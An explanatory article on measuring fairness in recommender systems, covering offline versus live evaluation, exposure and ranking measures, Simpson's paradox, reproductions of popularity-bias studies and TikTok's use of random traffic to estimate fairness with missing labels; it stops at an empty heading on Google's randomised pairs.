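# Offline fairness evaluation, live user feedback and continuous monitoring in recommender systems

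## Recommender systems, logged data and the meaning of fairness

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person is most likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. The items may be songs, films, products, news stories, job openings or other people. Streaming services, online shops and social networks all use recommenders. These systems affect both their users, who may get good or poor suggestions, and the people whose work they list, who may be seen or overlooked. Since about 2017, a growing number of researchers have asked whether recommenders treat both groups fairly. They usually answer by computing a score from records of past behaviour, before any user has seen the new system's suggestions. That score may not match what people experience after launch.

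In a hypothetical case, a music streaming service tests a new recommender on last year's listening records before launching it. The recommendations suit listeners over 60 almost exactly as well as listeners under 30, and independent artists hold 40% of the recommended places, the same as their share of the catalogue. The engineers count both results as a pass and launch the recommender. Two months later, older listeners are complaining that the home page keeps recommending the same narrow range of songs, and independent artists report that their plays have dropped.

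The arithmetic was correct, but the listening records came from the old recommender, which had only shown older listeners that narrow range of songs. The test could therefore check little more than whether the new system found songs within that range. The independent artists did get 40% of the places, but mostly at the bottom of the list, where few people look.

### From catalogue to ranked list, and from list to log

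Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describes a recommender as a system that predicts how relevant each item is to a given user, sorts the items by that prediction, and shows the top of the sorted list. It typically shows between one and twenty items because screens are small.

Most of the difficulty in recommendation lies in predicting what users will like. Collaborative filtering, one of the most common methods, assumes that people with similar histories will like similar things. A matrix factorisation model, for instance, learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item, then predicts a score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Content-based methods look for items whose attributes (genre, author, subject) resemble those of items the user liked before. Both approaches rely on records of what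 users did.

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) represents each entry in an interaction log as a triple (u, i, τ), made up of a user, an item, and whatever else the platform noted about the event, such as the type of action and the time. One entry might record that listener 4821 played song 77 on Tuesday evening. A platform can also record which songs it offered and in what order, including the ones the listener ignored. Logged data, in the full sense, includes both what a deployed system showed and how users responded, but the datasets that researchers share often hold only the responses.

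Those responses can be explicit or implicit. Users give explicit feedback when they rate an item, answer a survey or complain. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the platform takes as a sign of preference, such as clicks, watch time and purchases. Most systems learn from implicit feedback because platforms can collect it without asking users for it, but it is indirect evidence of preference. A user may click because an item interests them or because its headline is misleading. A missing click is even harder to interpret, since the user may have disliked the item or never seen it.

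In offline evaluation, researchers test a new recommender on logged data without showing its recommendations to users. They divide the log into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. Often they also set aside a validation set for choosing among versions of the model. Once the model is finished, they check how many of the interactions in the test set appear near the top of its recommendation lists.

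The split can be random, for example with 80% of entries for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Mancino and colleagues note that a random split can put a user's later behaviour in the training set and earlier behaviour in the test set, so the model learns from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. A time-aware split avoids this by sorting the entries by date. Rampisela cites recent work in favour of a single cut-off date for all users, which most closely matches the situation of a real system at launch.

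However researchers split the log, offline evaluation assumes, as Mancino and colleagues state, that a model that predicts the withheld interactions well will also recommend well. This assumption is reasonable but limited. The log holds no response to a song the listener never came across, so recommending that song usually counts as a wrong answer, even if the listener would have loved it.

An A/B test avoids that problem by observing how users respond to the new system. The platform randomly assigns users to the current version or the new one and compares how the two groups behave. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce is due to the system. The test captures responses to the lists that the new system actually makes, including items that no earlier system offered to those users. It is the main form of live evaluation, meaning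 any evaluation that uses the behaviour or answers of people who receive the recommendations. It is also slow and expensive, and it requires a working platform with many users, which few university researchers have. User studies, in which a small number of recruits try a prototype, are easier to arrange, though the recruits know they are being studied. Rampisela describes a common practice in which researchers use offline tests to eliminate the weaker models, then test the rest with people.

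### Fair to whom

User-side fairness means that a system serves different groups of users equally well. A job site fails at this if it keeps showing women less relevant openings than men with the same qualifications. Provider-side fairness means that items, or the people who supply them, get a justified share of exposure. Exposure is either the attention an item can expect, which analysts estimate from its position in the list, or the attention it receives, which they observe from what people view. On a recruitment site where employers search for candidates, the applicants are the items rather than the users, and a system that ranks two equally qualified applicants far apart is unfair to the lower one as a provider.

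The interests of users and providers can conflict. A film service that recommended niche titles to everybody would spread exposure more evenly across films but annoy many of its users.

Researchers usually test fairness between groups, which requires labelling each person or item with a recorded or inferred attribute such as gender, age band or popularity. (Individual fairness, which means treating similar individuals similarly, needs no groups but does need an agreed measure of similarity.) Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, point out that researchers often choose groups without arguing why a difference between them would be wrong. Heavy users of a shop, for example, tend to get better recommendations than occasional ones because the system has more data on them. Some films are unpopular because they are bad, which may justify recommending them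 less often. Some researchers even argue that paying subscribers should get better recommendations than people who use a service for free. No formula can settle whether such differences are unfair, so a fairness score is only as sound as the argument for what "equally well" or "justified share" means.

### Three measures

For user-side fairness, the usual starting point is ranking quality, and the most common measure of that is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It gives credit for each relevant item in a list, with less credit further down:

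DCG = sum over positions k of rel(k) / log2(1 + k)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible ordering)

In an offline test, rel(k) is typically 1 if the item at position k is in the user's held-out data and 0 otherwise. Suppose a listener's held-out data contains two songs. A list with those songs in positions 1 and 4 has a DCG of 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best ordering would put them in positions 1 and 2, for a DCG of 1.63, so the list's nDCG is 1.43 / 1.63 = 0.88. If the songs were in positions 3 and 5, the nDCG would be 0.54.

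The fairness measure is then the difference between group averages:

gap = | average nDCG in group A − average nDCG in group B |

Deldjoo and colleagues call this kind of comparison the simplest way to evaluate group fairness. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, list it as the "group utility difference" and note that researchers also compute it with other measures of quality. If the invented music service averaged 0.42 for listeners under 30 and 0.41 for those over 60, its gap was 0.01. The gap would be zero if both groups got equally bad lists.

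On the provider side, a common approach gives every position a weight that stands for the attention it is likely to attract, then works out what fraction of the total weight goes to a group:

exposure share of group G = (sum of weights of positions held by G) / (sum of weights of all positions)

Position k has weight 1/log2(1 + k), the same discount as in nDCG. In an example list of five items, independent artists hold the last two places.

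| Position | Artist | Weight | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | major label | 1.000 | 33.9% |
| 2 | major label | 0.631 | 21.4% |
| 3 | major label | 0.500 | 17.0% |
| 4 | independent | 0.431 | 14.6% |
| 5 | independent | 0.387 | 13.1% |

The independents have 40% of the places but about 28% of the exposure (0.818 out of 2.948). In positions 1 and 2, they would have had 55% of the exposure. The invented service's engineers missed the problem because they counted places rather than exposure. Deldjoo and colleagues describe two published measures that differ in the same way. Both compare a provider group's presence in the recommendations with its share of the catalogue, but "disparate visibility" counts appearances, while "disparate exposure" also discounts for position.

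The weights are a guess about how people look at a list. On a phone that shows two songs at a time, attention may fall off much faster than the logarithm implies, in which case the independents' real share would be below 28%.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, needs no groups at all. If eᵢ is the total exposure of item i across all users' lists, n is the number of items and ē is their average exposure, then

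Gini = (sum over all pairs i, j of | eᵢ − eⱼ |) / (2 n² ē)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 when one item in a very large catalogue gets all of it. For the five songs in the table, it is 0.19. If the catalogue also held five songs that the system never recommends, it would rise to 0.60. Exposure has to be added up across users before the coefficient is very informative. If five listeners each got the original five songs in a different rotation, so that every song appeared once in every position, each song would have the same total exposure and the coefficient would be 0. A high value shows that exposure is concentrated on a few items. Deldjoo and colleagues caution that these need not be the popular ones, though in practice they usually are.

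None of these formulas requires offline data. A platform could compute the nDCG gap from last year's log or this morning's clicks, and exposure from simulated lists or the lists it showed users.

### How researchers have tested fairness so far

Published research mostly evaluates fairness offline. An April 2023 survey by Deldjoo and colleagues examined the research methods of 83 technical papers on fairness in recommendation. Six involved human participants, and three reported field tests on a running system. Of the 157 papers in the full survey, only 16 considered an environment that changes over time.

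Live evaluation is even rarer in research on user-side fairness. Vassøy and Langseth (2024) found 47 peer-reviewed studies from January 2016 to October 2022 that proposed a method for user-side fairness and tested how fair it was. None evaluated either recommendation quality or fairness live. More than half (27) used a version of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Vassøy and Langseth attribute the shortage of better data partly to privacy, because few companies can release behavioural records that include people's gender or age.

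The three field tests do not necessarily conflict with Vassøy and Langseth's figure of zero. In one of them, LinkedIn gave a randomly chosen half of the recruiters using its hiring tool a re-ranked list with a more representative gender balance. That test concerned fairness to the candidates in the list, so it was a provider-side test and outside Vassøy and Langseth's scope.

Research on neighbouring topics also relies mostly on offline experiments. In *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed work on the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. They found four user studies, all from 2015 or earlier, and one field test. Bauer, Zangerle and Said (2024) reviewed 57 papers from 2017 to 2022 about evaluation itself and found that even in these, offline experiments were the most common type,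 and live tests mostly appeared alongside another method.

Later counts suggest that little has changed, but none of them repeats the count for user-side fairness, so the figure of zero out of 47 describes research only up to October 2022. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) searched specifically for bias-reduction methods that had been tested either live or in a simulation with repeated retraining. It screened 347 papers and kept 24. By its classification, ten of the 24 ran an A/B test, and only three of those ten reported a fairness measure. Two of those three also ran simulations, so their fairness figures may not come from real users.

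In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Da Silva and Jannach (2025) surveyed methods that match the mix of items in a recommendation list to the mix of a user's past interests, some of which aim at fairness. They found that 88% of studies were offline, 8% were user studies, and one was a live experiment. That experiment is also one of the ten in Stoecker and colleagues' collection, which classifies it as a test of performance only. Adding up the surveys' counts would therefore overstate the already small number of live studies. In their 2026 survey, Mancino and colleagues report that more than 70% of all recommender studies rely on offline evaluation, but they take the figure from a 2023 review, so it is not evidence of a recent trend.

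These are all counts of publications. A company can break down an A/B test by age or gender and never publish the result, and the literature doesn't show how many do this. Of the 24 studies that Stoecker and colleagues kept, 17 had at least one author from industry, which is consistent with the practical obstacle that live testing requires access to a platform.

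## How offline fairness scores depend on the measure and the data split

Two offline fairness scores can rank the same recommenders differently. Suppose a platform wants to know which of two recommenders would leave independent artists better off. If the first recommender ranks higher on one score and the second ranks higher on the other, at most one of the scores can correctly predict the live outcome. The scores may conflict because of their formulas, how analysts average over users, or how they use the test data.

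### Scores without a common scale

Rampisela's thesis examines more than 29 fairness measures, some of them new. Several of the existing ones start from a simple count of how many users' lists each item appears in. If m users each get a list of k items from a catalogue of n, there are km places to fill. With cᵢ as the number of lists that include item i, four of these measures are:

Jain's index = (km)² / (n × sum of cᵢ²)

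coverage = (number of items with cᵢ above 0) / n

entropy = − sum over items of pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = cᵢ / km

satisfied share = (number of items with cᵢ at or above km/n, rounded down) / n

A higher score means a fairer result on all four measures. Jain's index, which comes from research on computer networks, drops when a few items take many of the places. Coverage depends on how many items appear at least once, not on how often each one appears. Entropy is highest when all items appear equally often. The satisfied share is the proportion of items that get at least an equal portion of the places.

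In this example, three listeners each get two songs from a catalogue of five, which makes six places. In one outcome, three songs appear twice each. In another, the same three songs appear three times, twice and once. The other two songs never appear in either outcome. The table compares three of the measures with the Gini coefficient, for which lower is fairer. Every place counts equally, whatever its position.

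| Measure | Counts 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | Counts 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | Worst possible | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Entropy (log base 5) | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.97 |

A Jain's index of 0.51 looks middling on a scale from 0 to 1. But the index cannot fall below 0.40 here, even if everyone gets the same two songs, and it cannot rise above 0.90, because six places do not divide evenly among five songs. Rampisela's correction rescales each score to the range it can reach:

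corrected score = (score − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

This correction lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.23, much nearer the unfair end. It matters most in small catalogues, such as a list of insurance products, because the lowest possible value of Jain's index is k/n, the number of recommendations divided by the number of items in the catalogue. For ten recommendations from the 3,307 films in one of Rampisela's datasets, the minimum is only 0.003.

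Entropy has a worse problem. It is undefined if any item appears in nobody's list, because the formula then includes the logarithm of zero. This happened with all seven recommenders that Rampisela tested, on all six datasets. Leaving the missing items out of the sum fixes it.

Under some conditions, other measures give the same score whatever is recommended. If the lists have fewer places in total than there are items, an equal portion rounds down to zero, so every item counts as satisfied and the satisfied share is a perfect 1. Another measure, II-D, compares the exposure each item gets from each user with what a random ordering would give. When every user gets a single list, each list assigns the same k position weights, so the score is the same whichever k items receive them. All seven recommenders therefore scored 0.00097 on a dataset from the music service Last.fm. Rampisela advises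 against using either measure under these conditions.

Even the measures that respond to the lists tend to give scores in different parts of their ranges. On the Last.fm data, the neural recommender MultiVAE scored 0.13 on Jain's index, 0.68 on coverage and 0.78 on the Gini coefficient. It scored 0.00002 on AI-D, a relative of II-D for which 0 is best. Depending on the measure, a reader could judge the same lists very unfair, moderately fair or almost perfectly fair.

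Rampisela built an artificial dataset of 1,000 users and 10,000 items. At one stage, one item appeared in every list and the other 9,000 places each held a different item. Coverage was 0.90, but Jain's index was about 0.01 because its formula squares the number of times each item appears, and one item appeared 1,000 times.

The measures agree much better on how systems rank by fairness. Rampisela checked this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures put all systems in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Between the exposure measures, τ ranged from 0.81 to 1 on a MovieLens dataset. The fairest system still depended on the measure. Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) narrowly scored best on Jain's index (0.068 against 0.065 for MultiVAE), while MultiVAE scored best on coverage, the satisfied share and the Gini coefficient.

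Rampisela recommends the original formulas only for comparing systems, and the corrected ones for judging how close a single system comes to the fairest possible result. Even with corrected scores, each measure needs its own pass mark, because 0.5 on one does not mean the same as 0.5 on another. The formulas also imply that offline and live scores may be hard to compare, because the best and worst possible values depend on catalogue size, list length and the number of users, all of which may differ between an old log and current traffic.

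### Adding relevance to the formula

None of these formulas accounts for whether users wanted the items. Joint measures are meant to combine exposure and relevance in a single number. *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, 2024) tested them on four datasets and four recommenders and found that most correlate weakly with one another and sometimes conflict.

One recommender's lists for a large MovieLens dataset show how far apart the scores can be. Three of the joint measures run from 0 (fairest) to 1:

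- "Item worse-off" is the share of items that do at least 10% worse than they would under a random ordering, counting only exposure to users who find them relevant. The score was 0.95.
- The Hellinger distance compares how relevance is distributed over the items with how users' expected interactions are distributed. The score was 0.22.
- AI-F takes the average exposure that each item receives, subtracts what it would receive in an ideal ranking, squares the difference and averages over items. The score was 0.000 to three decimal places.

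AI-F is so low partly because each user has few relevant items in the test data. Most of the differences are close to zero, and squaring makes them even smaller.

The joint measures also rank systems differently, with τ as low as −0.93 for some pairs of measures. Rampisela found that three of the nine mostly track relevance, four mostly track exposure, and two follow neither consistently. In another artificial test, 1,000 users started with the same ten items, which were irrelevant to all but one user. Rampisela replaced these step by step until every user had ten different, relevant items. Five of the joint measures stayed between 0 and 0.0015 throughout, so even the worst lists scored as almost perfectly fair.

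Rampisela advises measuring fairness and relevance separately. To choose a system that balances the two, the thesis proposes a method called distance to Pareto frontier. An algorithm first builds the most relevant lists that the test data allow, then makes them gradually fairer, recording the best available trade-off at each step. Analysts pick the balance they want on the resulting curve and measure how far each real system is from that point. This avoids the compressed scales of the joint measures, but the curve is built from the test data, so any gaps in the data affect it.

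For user fairness, the choice between comparing groups and comparing individuals matters at least as much. Rampisela gives an example with 912 users in two groups, one of 11 people and one of 901, whose average nDCG was 0.546 and 0.471 respectively. The Gini coefficient between the two group averages was 0.037, which looks very fair. Across the 912 individuals it was 0.446, because some people in each group got much better recommendations than others. Rampisela handpicked these groups, but in tests with eight recommenders and three datasets, group scores also hid differences between individuals, however the users were grouped. The system that was fairest to groups was not reliably the fairest to individuals, so the thesis recommends reporting both group and individual fairness.

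### When the total reverses the result

Two analysts can also reach opposite conclusions with the same measure if they average over users differently. Suppose a platform has two segments of users and two groups of providers, A and B. Exposure here is the share of a provider group's relevant items that the recommender shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
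| Segment 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Total | 82 of 110 (75%) | 39 of 110 (35%) |

Group B leads by ten points in both segments, yet group A leads overall by 75% to 35%. This is because the recommender is much better at showing relevant items to segment 1, where most of group A's relevant items are.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A well-known case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Men had a higher overall admission rate because they applied more often to departments that admitted a larger share of applicants, but women had a slight advantage among applicants to the same department.

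Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, point out that published provider-side measures differ in exactly this way. Some compare the exposure of relevant items separately for each user and then average the differences. Others pool all the relevant items first. The paper proves that the pooled gap is a combination of the per-user gap and the effect of which users each group's items suit. In a slightly simplified form, with segments standing in for users:

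overall gap = sum over segments of [ w × (A's exposure − B's exposure) + (a/A_total − b/B_total) × r ]

w = ab/(a + b) × (1/A_total + 1/B_total)

Here a and b are the numbers of relevant items from each group in the segment, A_total and B_total are their totals over all segments, and r is the average exposure of all relevant items in the segment. In the example, the first term sums to about −3 percentage points, which reflects B's lead within the segments. The second sums to about +42 because A's items are concentrated in segments where r is high. Together they give A's overall lead of 39 points.

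Prost and colleagues identify two reasons why r varies between users. One is performance, which is how well the system ranks relevant items above irrelevant ones for each user, and it may be poor for casual users. The other is competition among relevant items. If a user would like hundreds of items, most of them cannot be near the top, however good the ranking is.

Platforms often can't calculate the per-user gap directly because they don't know several relevant items for the same user. Prost and colleagues estimate it by reweighting the pooled data so that both groups' relevant items come from the same mix of users. If each segment in the example had equal weight, B would lead 60% to 50%. In 160 simulations with varying performance and competition, the pooled gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 0.9 for the reweighted estimate.

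They then applied the method to a real recommender, using randomly boosted items to find out what users liked. Relevant items from one provider group got less exposure in the pooled comparison but more after reweighting. This shows that the reversal happens in practice, but its size is unknown because the paper omits the exposure figures, which are sensitive. The result also depends on which user characteristics the analysts controlled for.

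Both comparisons are legitimate. A provider whose income depends on total attention has reason to care about the pooled gap, even if the ranking favours nobody within a segment. An engineer looking for bias in the ranking needs the per-user gap. The pooled gap can also change after launch just because the mix of users shifts.

### Three studies of popularity bias, repeated

How researchers use the test data can change the conclusion as much as the formula can. Between 2019 and the early 2020s, three teams asked whether recommenders push popular items on people with niche tastes. The first study, on films, found that niche users had the largest increase in popularity between the films they had chosen themselves and the films recommended to them. A repeat with books found the same pattern. A repeat with music found no clear difference between user groups, although every algorithm it tested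 favoured popular items. Both repeat studies suggested that differences between the datasets might explain the conflicting results.

Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, tested that explanation by running 11 algorithms on all three datasets with each study's evaluation strategy. All three teams had used 80% of the ratings for training and 20% for testing, but they differed in which items they allowed the algorithm to recommend. The table shows how that choice affected the correlation between how often users rated a film and how often one algorithm, NMF, recommended it. It also shows the effect on the average nDCG of BPR's music recommendations for niche users and for fans of popular artists.

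| Items the algorithm could recommend | Popularity correlation (NMF, films) | nDCG, niche users (BPR, music) | nDCG, fans of popular artists (BPR, music) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any the user had not rated in the training set (film study) | −0.05 | 0.236 | 0.479 |
| Only those the user had rated in the test set (music study) | 0.80 | 0.655 | 0.677 |
| All items, including those already rated (book study) | −0.05 | 0.188 | 0.352 |

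For the same algorithm and dataset, the film study's strategy gives a user-side gap of 0.243, while the music study's strategy gives a gap of 0.022, which was not statistically significant. An engineer would see a serious problem with the first strategy and almost none with the second.

The music study's strategy recommends only items from each user's test set, so the algorithm has very little effect on which items are recommended. If a user has rated eight items in the test set and the list has room for ten, all eight go in, whatever the algorithm predicts. Popular items are in many users' test sets, so they appear in many lists, which produces a strong correlation with popularity for every algorithm on every dataset. The strategy also raises nDCG for everyone, because the list contains only items that the user chose.

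A smaller change, such as whether a method can repeat items from the training set, can also matter. With the music data, a method that recommends items similar to those a user already has showed a correlation of 0.56 when repeats were allowed and −0.02 when they were not.

The dataset and the choice of algorithms also affected the results. With the film study's strategy, the average correlation across algorithms was 0.39 for books, 0.28 for films and 0.23 for music. But the book recommendations also covered the largest share of the catalogue, which would normally suggest less popularity bias. Four of the 11 algorithms, including BPR, consistently favoured popular items, and only the book study had originally tested those four.

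Even the definition of a niche user could reverse the result. Daniil and colleagues measured the change in popularity for each group as

change = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of items in users' profiles) / average popularity of items in users' profiles × 100%

For one algorithm on the music data, the increase was 120% for niche users and 87% for fans of popular artists when people were grouped by how many popular artists they played. The music study had instead grouped people by a score for how closely their listening matched that of everyone in the much larger original dataset. With those groups, the increase was 66% for niche users and 122% for fans of popular artists.

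The effect of algorithm settings is less certain. Daniil and colleagues used the software's default settings, whereas the film study tuned its algorithms to reach similar accuracy. For one common method, Daniil and colleagues got different results from the film and book studies even with the same data and strategy. They suspect that tuning and software differences were responsible, but tested neither. They also split each dataset only once, at random, so their experiments don't measure how much a different split, or one based on dates, would have changed the scores.

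Daniil and colleagues consider the film study's strategy the most suitable of the three because it most closely resembles a live system recommending items a user has not yet rated.

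## Missing labels and the use of random traffic

The test data contain no rating from the user for most of the films that an algorithm can recommend under this strategy. If the system never showed a user an item, the user's preference for it is unknown. Researchers call this a missing label, and offline tests usually count it as a dislike. A recommender that rarely shows one group's items also collects few labels for them, so the log misses a larger share of the liked items from that group. This distorts fairness scores more than if the log missed the same share for every group.

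Some measures do not need these labels. A platform knows what it showed, so it can calculate exposure shares and the Gini coefficient from the log alone. Missing labels are a problem for measures of whether the system shows people the items they would like.

Dong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels*, studied this problem with data from the video platform TikTok. They used a provider-side measure called ranking-based equal opportunity:

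U_k = P(shown | liked, group k)

penalty = (standard deviation of U_1, …, U_K) / (mean of U_1, …, U_K)

Here "liked" covers every item a user likes or would like, whether or not the system showed it. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in which a user would like a video by a creator in group k. If the system showed the user the video in 200 of those cases, U_k is 0.2. The penalty is zero when U_k is the same for all K groups.

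With two groups, the penalty simplifies to | U_1 − U_2 | / (U_1 + U_2). Dong and colleagues use a limit of 11.1%, which they derive from the "80% rule", a rule of thumb from US employment law. Under this rule, the worse-off group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. At exactly 80%, the penalty is 0.2 / 1.8 = 11.1%.

### Why the log is not enough

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented datasets. Each number in the table is a count of user–item pairs.

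| | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | B, group 1 | B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and liked | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Not shown, would be liked | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Not shown, would be disliked | 100,000 | 100,000 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| U_k | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In dataset A, the system found everything that users would like, so the penalty is 0. In dataset B, it missed half of what they would like from group 1. B has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its penalty is 1/3, which is three times the 11.1% limit. This standard deviation divides by the number of groups, as the limit assumes. The paper mistakenly gives B a penalty of 2/3, which matches a general formula in its appendix that contains an extra factor equal to the number of groups.

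The log contains only the first row of the table, which is the same in A and B. Counting missing labels as dislikes makes B look the same as A. This gives any running system a perfect score, because every item counted as liked is then one the system showed. Leaving out the items it never showed has the same effect.

The general proof uses the same idea and applies to any log in which users liked at least one shown item from every group. If all the missing labels are dislikes, every U_k is 1 and the penalty is 0. If the missing labels for group 1 are likes instead, U_1 falls to 1/(1 + α), where α is the ratio of unshown to shown liked items in group 1. The other groups stay at 1, so the penalty is above 0. An algorithm that uses only the log has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same number, which cannot be right for both. For datasets A and B, it must be wrong by at least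 1/6 on one of them.

If users would have liked all 100,000 unshown items from group 1, α would be 1,000 and the penalty would be 0.998. The same log is therefore compatible with almost any penalty between 0 and 1.

Training a model to predict the missing labels does not solve the problem. Two models can be equally accurate on the items the system showed but very different on the rest, and the log doesn't show which is better. However, the theorem describes a worst case, since it assumes nothing about the unshown items. Analysts who have good reason to think that preferences for shown and unshown items are related can narrow the range, but they can't check that assumption against the log.

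User-side fairness is easier to measure, at least once a system is running. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the share of shown items that each user group liked, which requires no labels for unshown items. They argue that this is a reasonable measure of success because users would normally like more items than the list can hold, so a perfect list would contain only liked items. The argument is weaker for a group whose tastes the catalogue barely covers. The measure also does not help with an offline test of a new recommender, which may recommend items that the old one never showed.

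Missing group labels are a separate problem. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Kırnap, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2021) proposes labelling a sample of items and estimating the fairness measure from that sample.

### Estimating preferences from random traffic

The missing evidence can come from random traffic, a small share of requests answered with randomly chosen items. In Dong and colleagues' design, each request has a chance, typically below 0.1%, of receiving items picked uniformly from the whole candidate pool. All other requests, called default traffic, get the usual recommendations. Prost and colleagues' randomly boosted items served a similar purpose.

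Random traffic shows how common liked items are in each group before the recommender makes its selection. By Bayes' theorem,

U_k = P(liked, group k | shown) / P(liked, group k) × P(shown)

The numerator can be estimated from default traffic and the denominator from random traffic:

Q_k = share of default rows in which the item is from group k and the user liked it

P_k = share of random rows in which the item is from group k and the user liked it

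estimated U_k = Q_k / P_k

This estimate leaves out P(shown), the chance that the default system shows a random item in response to a random request. P(shown) is very hard to measure on a large platform, but it is the same for every group, so it cancels out of the penalty.

A simulated case from the paper shows how much the correction can matter.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q (default traffic) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
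| P (random traffic) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Q / P | 10 | 5 |

An analyst with only the default log would see 2.5 times as many liked items from group 2 as from group 1, and might conclude that the system favours group 2. But the random traffic shows that liked items from group 2 are five times as common to begin with. A liked item from group 1 is actually twice as likely to be shown. The penalty is 5/15, or 1/3, and group 2 is the one at a disadvantage. (The values 10 and 5 can exceed 1 because they leave out P(shown).)

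How much random traffic a platform needs depends mainly on how rare the liked items are. To estimate P_k to within a relative error of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

number of random rows = 3 / (P_k × ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For P_k = 0.01, an error of 10% and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 111,000 rows. If liked items from the group are a hundred times rarer, it rises to about 11 million. The formula is cautious, and a standard normal approximation gives about 38,000 rows in the first case. Dong and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each sample size and also found larger errors when liked items were rarer. The mean squared error was inversely proportional to the number of rows.

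An error of 10% is too large to check an 11.1% limit. If P_1 came out 10% too low and P_2 10% too high, a perfectly fair system would appear to have a penalty of 10%. Cutting the error to 3% takes about 1.2 million rows by the formula, or 420,000 by the normal approximation. A platform that made 100 million recommendations a day, 0.02% of them random, would need three weeks to collect even the smaller number. By then, users' preferences and the catalogue might have changed.

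### Two weeks of TikTok recommendations

Dong and colleagues tested their method on recommendations that TikTok made in Japan between 18 April and 1 May 2024. They sampled 150,000 rows of default traffic from each of the 14 days, for a total of 2.1 million. Random traffic was scarcer, so they took 150,000 rows from each seven-day period. They compared creators aged 18 to 24 with all others. A video counted as liked if the user pressed the like button, shared it, downloaded it, followed the creator, watched to the end or watched for a long time.

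On 13 of the 14 days, the penalty was significantly below the 11.1% limit. On 25 April it rose, and although the estimate was still below the limit, the margin of error was too large to rule out a breach. Dong and colleagues suggest that tests of other changes to the platform may have caused the rise, but they did not confirm this. Young adults were the advantaged group.

The margins of error come from a formula that needs only one pass through the data. They closely matched those from two bootstrap methods, which repeated the whole calculation on 100 resampled versions of the data and so took far more computing time. The bootstrap also put the bias of the penalty estimates below 3%, with no consistent direction.

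These results show that daily estimates are practical on a very large platform, but they are weaker evidence that TikTok treats creators fairly. The researchers all worked for TikTok or its owner, ByteDance, and examined one attribute in one country for two weeks. The limit is a convention from another field, and checking it every day increases the chance of a false alarm. The weekly random samples may also hide short-lived changes in what users like. If each daily estimate uses the sample for its week, as the design implies, an error in that sample would affect all seven days.

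The measure also pools all users, so it is open to Simpson's paradox. Outsiders can't check for this because the published dataset doesn't identify users or describe their tastes. Its seven columns cover only the six signs of liking and the creator's age group.

Random traffic supplies labels for unshown items, but it does not make the labels more accurate. A user may watch a video to the end without liking it, which produces a false like. These errors don't cancel out in Q_k / P_k, because random traffic contains more disliked videos than default traffic and therefore more false likes. Suppose users in the simulated case above finished 2% of the videos they disliked. With group 1 supplying a quarter of the disliked videos, as in the paper's simulation, the estimates would be 7.0 and 4.1 instead of 10 and 5. The penalty would be 0.27 instead of 0.33, so the system would look fairer than it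 is.

Dong and colleagues also simulated promoting or demoting young creators by resampling the default log with different weights for young and other creators, leaving the random traffic unchanged. Giving other creators 1.25 times the weight reduced the penalty, but doubling their weight increased it because the advantage passed to them. Doubling the weight of young creators also increased the penalty.

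The paper presents these results as charts, but an example with invented numbers shows why they differ. If a liked video by a young adult is 1.2 times as likely to be shown as one by another creator, the penalty is 0.2 / 2.2, or 9%. Weighting the other creators by 1.25 reduces the ratio to 0.96 and the penalty to 2%. Weighting them by 2 reduces the ratio to 0.6, which raises the penalty to 25% and puts young adults at a disadvantage. This reversal can't be seen from the penalty alone, so Dong and colleagues also report each group's relative utility, U_k divided by the mean, minus 1, which is negative for a disadvantaged group. The simulation assumes that users would respond to the extra videos as they did to those already in the log, which only a live test can check.

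The main drawback of random traffic is that some people get worse recommendations. The harm may be small at low volumes. When TikTok raised the share of random traffic from zero to 0.02%, the time that users spent on the platform each day rose by a statistically significant amount. Dong and colleagues think this may be because random videos help users discover new interests. They do not report the size of the increase, and more time on the platform need not mean more satisfaction. The result also may not hold at larger volumes, which might be needed for small provider groups. All A/B tests running on the same users can share the same random traffic, which reduces the total needed.

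In principle, random traffic could also improve offline tests of recommenders that have not launched, and Yahoo and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou have both released datasets that include it. Analysts could take the random items that users liked and check what fraction of each group's items the new system would have recommended. If the catalogue has millions of videos, however, hardly any of the random items would be among the few that the new system recommends, so the estimate would be very imprecise.

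### Randomised pairs at Google

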